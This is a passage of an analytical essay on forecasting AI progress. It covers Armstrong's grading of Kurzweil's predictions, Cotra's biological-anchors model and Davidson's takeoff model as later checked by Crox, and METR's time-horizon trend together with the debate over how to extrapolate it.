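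To get independent grades, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. He published the results in 2013 in *Assessing Kurzweil*, along with those of a separate group recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers.

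| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some answers fell in between or were impossible to judge. The Youtopia result deserves less weight, since nobody randomised which statements those volunteers saw.

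Much of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment and the volunteers' comes from how he interprets his predictions. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk and noted that many devices contain more than one processor.

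Kurzweil also gives himself leeway on timing. He forecast a 20-petaflop supercomputer (20 million billion operations a second) by 2009. The fastest machine in 2010 reached about an eighth of that speed, and IBM's 20-petaflop Sequoia was due to start work in 2012. Kurzweil argues that a few years hardly matter, because his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair reply to someone who said "never", but it would also excuse a miss in 2029. He has said that his vision would still be "essentially correct" if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033. Leeway can't explain the whole gap, because Armstrong's graders also accepted anything that had come true by 2011.

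The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. Kurzweil's own counts of his predictions also differ. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment of the same book with only 108 predictions, of which he rated 102 entirely or essentially correct.

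Armstrong considers Kurzweil very poor at self-assessment but still an acceptable forecaster, since random guesses this specific would rarely come true. It is hard to say how much better than chance he did, because nobody has a baseline and many of the predictions depend on one another. For example, if chips had stopped improving, his forecasts for laptops and supercomputers would have failed together.

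The volunteers judged Kurzweil's 2019 predictions about virtual reality especially harshly, and his prediction that carbon nanotubes would replace silicon in computer chips also failed. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that he tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did better on software. Speech recognition and live machine translation became good enough for ordinary conversation only shortly before his deadline, and the commenter doubted that anyone extending the trends of 1999 would have predicted this.

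## Cotra and Davidson: dating AGI by the compute it needs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train a human-level AI, an estimate Moravec and Kurzweil had left out. The foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the foundation had $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, so a lot depended on her answer. Her draft, more than 200 pages with appendices, put the median date in the early 2050s.

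Cotra set out to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effect would rival the industrial revolution's. In practice, she asked what it would take to train a single system that could do most economically valuable work, which is close to the usual definition of AGI.

### Six anchors for the threshold

Nobody knew how much compute such a system would need, so Cotra made guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. The table gives her median estimate for each anchor, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the weight she gave it.

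| Anchor | What it assumes | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns from about as much computation as a person does while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Network about as large as the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons lasting hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
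| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons lasting weeks or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | AI needs as much computation as all animal brains have ever done | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, the figure Erdil later used for a human "training run" and ten times what Moravec's estimate of the brain implies. Cotra set the requirement far higher because she didn't expect the algorithms of 2020 to learn as efficiently as a child. For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation of every animal brain since the first neurons. About 10^25 operations a second over several hundred million years comes to roughly 10^41 operations.

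The three horizon anchors differ in how long the AI must work before it finds out whether it did well. A system that predicts the next word finds out at once, but one that is learning to run a company might wait months for a single lesson. The cost of training is

training compute = *F* × *H* × *D*

where *F* is the number of operations the system performs per second, *H* is the horizon in seconds, and *D* is the number of lessons. A longer horizon raises the cost in proportion. Each step from short to medium to long makes training about 3,000 times more expensive.

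The genome anchor assumes a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

The six weights add up to 90%. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The three anchors that require the least compute hold 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the midpoint of the distribution falls within that anchor.

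### From a threshold to a date

The model has four inputs: the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, the rate of algorithmic progress, the price of compute, and the amount a developer will spend on one training run. For each year, Cotra multiplied the spending by the compute a dollar would buy to get the largest affordable run. She lowered her distribution of compute requirements to account for algorithmic progress by that year, then calculated what share of it the run would cover. That share was the probability that somebody could afford to train transformative AI by then.

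She expected the first billion-dollar training run in 2025. After that, spending would keep growing until a single run cost 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. She also capped algorithmic improvement, with limits ranging from two orders of magnitude for the anchors requiring the least compute to five for the evolution anchor.

The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052, and almost 80% by 2100. Later writers put the median anywhere from 2050 to 2053. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040 and said the change came mostly from further thought and conversation rather than events.

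### Davidson replaces the threshold with a slope

In Cotra's model, AI contributes nothing to progress until it crosses the threshold. Her colleague Tom Davidson changed this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023. In his model, AI takes over the economy's tasks gradually, and the share it can do rises with effective compute. Once AI does part of the research, it speeds up the rest.

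Davidson's central estimate was that full automation needs 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He put AI that can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and AI that can do 1% at 10^30. He based the gaps between these figures on seven kinds of evidence, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. A task counts as automatable if an organisation could profitably hand it to AI after at most a year of adjustment, and he weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

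The model also assumes that investors "wake up" and raise spending as fast as they can once AI can do about 6% of all tasks and 20% of AI research tasks. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reports that the model's central result is about three years from 20% automation to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

Gradual automation moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Oddly, if the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, narrowing the gap between 20% and 100% automation makes AGI arrive later, because AI starts to help with research later.

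Davidson kept Cotra's basic approach to the threshold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method from Moravec through Cotra to Davidson, and then to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation. Epoch AI also developed the Direct Approach, which does not rely on biology. Sarma and colleagues describe its threshold as an upper bound derived from scaling laws, the measured relation between a network's performance and the compute and data used to train it. The two approaches can give substantially different dates.

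Several early checks on these models pointed to later dates. Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's report and offered five independent arguments for extending its median timelines. In the summer of 2022, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted some of the same quantities that Cotra had. Putting their answers into her model moves the median from about 2050 to about 2090. But the forecasters greatly underestimated spending on training. By Epoch AI's estimate of what GPT-4 cost to train, spending in 2022 had already passed what they predicted for 2024.

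### Crox's report card

Nobody can check the 2043 or 2053 dates yet, but the growth rates behind them are measurable. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's settings with Epoch AI's measurements.

| Yearly growth | Davidson's settings | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.9-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Compute per dollar | very slow | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | left out | included in the total below |
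| Total training compute | about 1.9-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | about 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | about 12-fold |

The spending figure in the middle column combines Davidson's settings for the growth of the world economy, the share of it spent on chips, and the share of chips used for training. His model capped that last share at 10%, which cut the growth of training compute to about 25% a year after 2029.

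In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander repeats Crox's comparison with slightly different totals. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it grew 10.7-fold. (He also uses 3.6 for the measured growth of training compute alone, which is a different quantity.) He puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Under the toy model's formula, covering that distance takes 12 / log 3.6, or about 22 years, at the expected rate, and 12 / log 10.7, or about 12 years, at the measured rate. Counting from 2020, AGI would arrive in about 2042 at the expected rate and 2032 at the measured one. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow.

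Most of the ten-year difference comes from algorithms. If Cotra had entered threefold algorithmic progress and changed nothing else, effective compute would have grown about 8.3-fold a year and the wait would have been 13 years. Correcting only the growth of training compute would have given a wait of 18 years.

Alexander says Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. But besides changing the growth rates, Crox cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a 5,000-fold reduction.

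| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | about 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower threshold only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox then drew up three scenarios, with dates of 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, which average to 2030. In two of them, growth slows as training runs become more expensive.

The lower threshold rests on weaker evidence than the growth rates. Crox judged that the best systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he admitted is hard to ground in data, and used Davidson's curve to work out how much more compute full automation would take. Starting from 1% instead raises the requirement only 2.5-fold, which is less than half a year of progress at the measured rate. The result depends far more on how much extra compute it takes to go from 1% to 100% automation. Crox's scenarios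 put this at anywhere from 4.5 to 8 orders of magnitude, a difference of more than three years even at twelvefold growth.

The measured growth rates may not last either. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, they will need an ever larger share of the world's AI chips, so their growth must eventually slow. In Crox's central scenario, it slows to 2.5-fold a year by 2029.

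### How one image study misled the forecast

Cotra said that algorithmic progress was the input she had spent the least time on, and that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six leading programs from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the program that had set the standard in 2012. The 2019 program needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of 1.7 a year.

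Cotra then lowered this rate. She argued that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark with a clear score, but couldn't do the same for transformative AI because nobody had built it. Its compute requirements would fall only as a side effect of progress on other tasks, and lowering them might take separate advances in vision, language and movement. She settled on a halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, which is equivalent to 1.2- to 1.4-fold progress a year.

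Cotra's argument for adjusting the study's rate was reasonable, but the adjustment moved her rate further from the measured threefold rate. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between her rate and the measured one. The other 70% was already present in the study's rate.

Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's performance was an easy target. Researchers had already found most of the simple ways to reach it with less compute, while the most advanced systems still had more room for improvement. He reports that later research found that the rate of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Progress in image recognition may also have been faster than the study suggested. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute it required halved every nine months.

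Cotra had little other evidence. The running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years, and Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields implied halving times between 13 and 36 months. Neither would have led her to expect threefold yearly progress, which means a halving time of under eight months.

Anyone correcting the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's spreadsheet would also have had to raise her limits on total improvement. She allowed the medium-horizon anchor three orders of magnitude between 2020 and the end of the century. At threefold progress a year, algorithms in her projection would reach that limit in a little over six years and stop improving in 2026.

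Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress still depend on what people measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the standard definition, which is how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures how much capability improves with compute held fixed. The GATE paper cites a study of language models that found compute requirements halving roughly every eight months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold progress a year, and Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts overall software progress at about 6.3-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold by tracking the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute.

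If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, Lifland's rate covers twelve orders of magnitude in about nine years and MIRI's covers them in five, which would have put AGI in 2025. MIRI's rate may be a good measure of how fast cheaper models catch up to a level already reached, but it shouldn't be used to project how fast the leading systems approach AGI.

Two further problems affect all these estimates. Some improvements don't carry over from one generation of AI to the next, so multiplying yearly gains together can overstate progress. Cotra also treated algorithms and compute as separate inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* instead assumes that researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms, though it describes this assumption as contestable. If the assumption is right, a slowdown in chips would also slow algorithmic progress.

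### Can the method constrain the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI risk since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that one can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He also expected new ideas that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Alexander illustrates this with airplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920. Yudkowsky thought that if existing methods wouldn't produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

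Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions the report didn't make. He saw the anchors as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Even a method that needs an enormous amount of compute, such as rerunning evolution, would eventually become affordable, so AGI should arrive no later than that. This is a better use of the evolution anchor than averaging it with the others. But the bound isn't strict, because Cotra counted only the compute for the animals' neurons, and simulating the world they evolved in could take many orders of magnitude more.

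In 2026 Alexander partly defended Cotra's forecast, arguing that it was right about the hard parts and was ruined by one badly estimated number. AI had improved mainly because developers built enormous data centres, he wrote, and effective compute had tracked the improvement well, with no new paradigm arriving. He also thought Yudkowsky had reasoned soundly about the date, because his reasoning allowed for AGI to come early through either existing methods or new ones.

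A rebuttal posted soon afterwards argued that the paradigm had changed. Since 2024 developers have improved AI by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which uses compute when the model runs instead of when it trains. The critic estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A reader partly defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gives a large one-time boost and can't replace bigger training runs.

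Cotra's model has no term for compute used after training. If that compute produces a large part of the gains, a forecaster who watches only training compute will underestimate progress, and the error won't show up in any of the model's four inputs.

The critic also objected to averaging the anchors. Rough estimates often work because errors partly cancel. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by less than fivefold. But this only helps when every factor is roughly right, and Cotra's anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41. Almost all the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, which are tiny but extremely numerous. Alexander had already argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the model gives nearly the same dates with only the most plausible anchor. The critic compared this to a growth forecast that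 includes the return of Christ at one end and alien technology at the other. The two might balance, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast.

Alexander is probably right about the median, given how the anchors are weighted. But if one anchor almost entirely determines the median, the other five add very little evidence for it.

His case for that anchor is also doubtful. He argues that by early 2026 AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that few human projects need years of unbroken work, so the right horizon must lie in between. But Cotra's horizon is the time an AI needs to learn from one attempt, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Developers trained language models largely on predicting the next word, where learning from each attempt takes almost no time, and those models later did tasks that take people hours. This suggests that long tasks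 need less training compute than Cotra feared.

### One or two inputs, entered as fixed numbers

The blogger nostalgebraist thought that most of the report was inessential, because its conclusion followed from assuming that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of it. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor striking the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating the date.

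Moore's Law turned out not to be the weak point, but nostalgebraist had also noted in passing that the algorithmic forecast was based on one paper about image recognition. Cotra had been open about this, and nostalgebraist's complaint was that "she spent time on the wrong things". Crox's results support the broader point. Changing the growth rates moved Davidson's date by about six years and changing the threshold moved it by about eight, which together account for the whole revision.

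Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found a related fault in 2022. Cotra gave the threshold a wide spread of values but entered the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in chip prices as single numbers, which made the model overconfident. If she had allowed effective compute to grow by anything from twofold to elevenfold a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 40 years at the slowest rate and under 12 at the fastest, even with the threshold known exactly. Her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving by the date that Alexander, in 2026, considered the current median forecast.

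Hobbhahn, helped by two more years of data, also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. Readers could vary Cotra's inputs themselves, but a formal sensitivity analysis with a range for each growth rate would have shown how much her forecast depended on those rates.

One of Alexander's readers suggested, less charitably, that the median may have been in the 2050s because that date sounded respectable, and that if the algorithmic rate had been higher, some other input would have been lower. Alexander doubts this because Hernandez and Brown's was the only study of its kind that Cotra could have used. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. So she did have discretion, but that doesn't show that social pressure influenced her choices,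 and evidence either way would be very hard to find.

### Kokotajlo's 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, used Cotra's model to reach a very different date. He recalls going through her spreadsheet around the time she published it, changing each input to a value he thought more likely, and getting a median of about 2030. In 2023 he said that replacing only her distribution of compute requirements with one he found reasonable was enough to give roughly that date.

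Yudkowsky took this as evidence against the method. He argued that if the same model gives one person 2030 and another 2050, each of them starts with an intuition and looks for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo disagreed, because he remembered that working with the model had shifted his intuitions. He accepted, though, that intuitions still played a central part and that people tend to fit models to them.

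Kokotajlo had earlier praised the model for assuming so little. A forecaster who thinks data will run short before compute does can still use it, by raising the compute requirement or slowing the rate at which it falls. But because the model can accommodate nearly any view, it does little to rule any out. Its structure gave no reason to prefer 2030 to 2050, so Kokotajlo's result isn't evidence that the structure is right, and won't be even if AGI arrives in 2030.

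The result does show that he and Cotra disagreed mainly about the threshold, which nobody can measure until an AI crosses it. They could have checked their growth rates against data every year, and by 2025 Crox had done so. Crox also tried to gauge the threshold indirectly, by estimating how much research AI could already do. The estimate supported a lower threshold, which Kokotajlo had also favoured, but it still depended on Davidson's guess about how much more compute the remaining tasks would need.

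## METR's time horizon: extending one measured trend

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how much compute AGI needs. In March 2025, METR published a trend in something it could test, the length of the software tasks that AI can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To extend the trend, a forecaster only has to assume that the doubling will continue, and needs no estimate of compute or of the brain. The chart became very popular, and according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a Google DeepMind engineer called it many people's introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

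### Reading a horizon off a success curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies 30-fold takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI tried each task about eight times.

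AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each one, the researchers fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into 50%. When *t* equals *h* the two logarithms cancel, so the AI has an even chance.

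Take an imaginary AI with a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. The curve gives these success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 90% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, though both doubled at almost the same rate.

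AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for an hour. Nor does it mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every one-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

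The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. This gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR trusts this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human times, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would have made it underestimate how long those tasks take and would change the slope.

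### The 2025 extrapolation against later measurements

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, which is about how long new employees take to settle in and start being useful. Their central estimate for when AI would reach it was mid-2029, with a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. They noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, and that the faster pace would bring the date forward to around 2027. But they had little confidence in the earlier date because it was based on only seven leading models.

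The table shows how horizons have grown. Most of the recent values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-measured 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Several others come from a list in the newsletter Understanding AI. The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which attributes it to The Information. The Claude models are Anthropic's and the rest are OpenAI's.

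| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

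Kwa and colleagues originally gave o3 a horizon of 110 minutes. If horizons had doubled every seven months from there, they would have reached about 13 hours by late November 2026. A week-long horizon of 40 hours is three times that, so the main extrapolation was too slow and the faster one was closer. A month-long horizon is now about two doublings away. At the pace Faisal reports, one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it in the summer of 2027. Even if the pace slowed to seven months per doubling again, they would reach it in early 2028, before the start of the range METR gave in 2025.

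People who expected a sharper acceleration were also wrong for a while. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on the tasks METR was then using.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated progress in her January 2026 forecast and may have overestimated it in her revision. In January, her median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 reached half of that median the next month. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then raised her guess to over 100 hours, if anyone could measure a horizon that long. A horizon of one 40-hour work week in late November would match her January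 80th percentile but be less than half of her revised guess.

### Running out of long tasks

METR can measure an AI's horizon well only if some of the test tasks are too hard for that AI. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. None was longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks over eight hours at least some of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

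The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. Horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones, partly because GPT-4's horizon was up to 57% shorter on the new tasks while GPT-5's was 55% longer. The new tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but only because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

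Time horizon estimates also depend on the curve fitted to the data. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole logistic curve, which makes the AI look better on long tasks than it is.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that the exponential trend was continuing. The new tasks therefore support the week-long horizon better than the old ones would have, though it can be compared only approximately with earlier values.

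### One exponential, or a faster one since 2024?

The simplest reading is that one exponential has held since 2019. METR found that an exponential fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. A single curve also fits a separate series, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, well between June 2023 and February 2026. However, that series uses a language model's estimates of how long tasks take humans, and it includes little data from before the suspected speed-up.

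Another reading is that growth switched to a faster exponential in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. Spending on this started small, so developers could increase it very quickly, and the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of all compute. Growth hadn't slowed by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

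The speed-up could in principle come from how time horizons are measured instead of from faster AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult each of the 228 tasks is for AI and finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard. A slight improvement can therefore take an AI from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which would exaggerate their progress in those years. But this can't explain the later growth, which was all above 30 minutes, so the acceleration looks real, at least on tasks like METR's. Horizons went from 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling every 3.4 months, and even the bottom of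 Opus 4.6's confidence interval implies a doubling every 4.7 months.

### Could the horizon become infinite?

Some forecasters think growth is superexponential. Kwa and colleagues accept that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, because it could do any task that people can, however long. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the doubling time would have to shrink at some point.

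The success curve shows one way this might happen. The imaginary AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 97% of one-minute tasks. Suppose its developers keep that figure the same but halve the slope, *β*, so that success falls half as quickly with task length. The 50% horizon rises from one hour to 60. If *β* fell to zero, the AI would do equally well at every length and would have no finite horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* examines whether *β* has been falling as models improve. The trend is noisy, and across companies it became statistically significant only with Opus 4.5. The paper recommends extrapolating the horizon itself and treating the slope as a reason to take an infinite horizon seriously. That seems right, because a few failures on easy tasks can change the slope a lot.

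In August 2025 Greenblatt reported doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, the pattern superexponential growth would produce. Later evidence for this is weaker. METR's January 2026 figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days, and the pace reported in November is about 110, so the doubling time doesn't seem to have kept shrinking, although the tasks changed in between. Steeper projections have done worse. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve in *AI 2027* called for four hours by the end of 2025.

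### The case for a slowdown

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani proposed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth might soon level off. They first fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then grows more slowly after its midpoint and flattens towards a ceiling. The fitted midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote.

They then built a model with two sources of progress:

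*h* = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and the *γ*s are constants. "Base" is the ability a model gets from more data and larger networks, and "reasoning" is what developers add by training it to think through a problem before answering. Each follows its own sigmoid over time. Base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, just as reasoning models were appearing, and reasoning was projected to reach its midpoint in June 2026. Because the two are multiplied, growth in reasoning can make up for slowing growth in base ability, and the total can look like one unbroken exponential. On this view, extending the exponential assumes that another breakthrough will arrive in time.

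The single sigmoid failed almost at once. Its midpoint was in June 2025, when the leading horizon was about 100 minutes, and a sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so the ceiling was about 200 minutes. METR had already put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in December, too late for the paper's data, which ended with a model from November. That estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with the ceiling, but even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is over five hours.

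The two-part model has held up better, mainly because it predicted a later slowdown. It predicted that growth would start to slow after June 2026, and the November update showed no sign of that. But five months is a short time, and METR's measurements around the midpoint were in the range METR had called unreliable. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a firm forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible.

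Ge and colleagues' statistical case was weaker than it looked. The sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they measured errors in minutes. Missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of ten therefore adds almost nothing, while missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% gives a squared error of about 300. As a result, a handful of recent models decided the comparison. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal proportional errors at every length. The two-part model also has more parameters than the exponential, which makes a close fit easier, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge.

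### Why the points can't settle it

The curves differ least in the period that has data. If an exponential and a sigmoid start out together, doubling every four months, the sigmoid is only 11% below the exponential a year before its midpoint and 50% below at the midpoint. METR's uncertainty about a single horizon is often a factor of two in each direction. Much of that error is common to all models and cancels out when comparing them, but enough remains to hide an 11% difference. METR adds that when only the early part of a sigmoid is visible, tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

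A superexponential trend is just as hard to spot early on. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the third doubling finishes only two months earlier than it would on an exponential trend, yet the curve reaches infinity in under six years.

Testing more models would help only partly, because the answer also depends on the units used to measure ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, "exponential" describes the growth of the horizon, not of the underlying ability. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is an example. They also warn that there might be another flat stretch, or a steep one, for tasks longer than 30 hours, and we can't tell which from the existing data.

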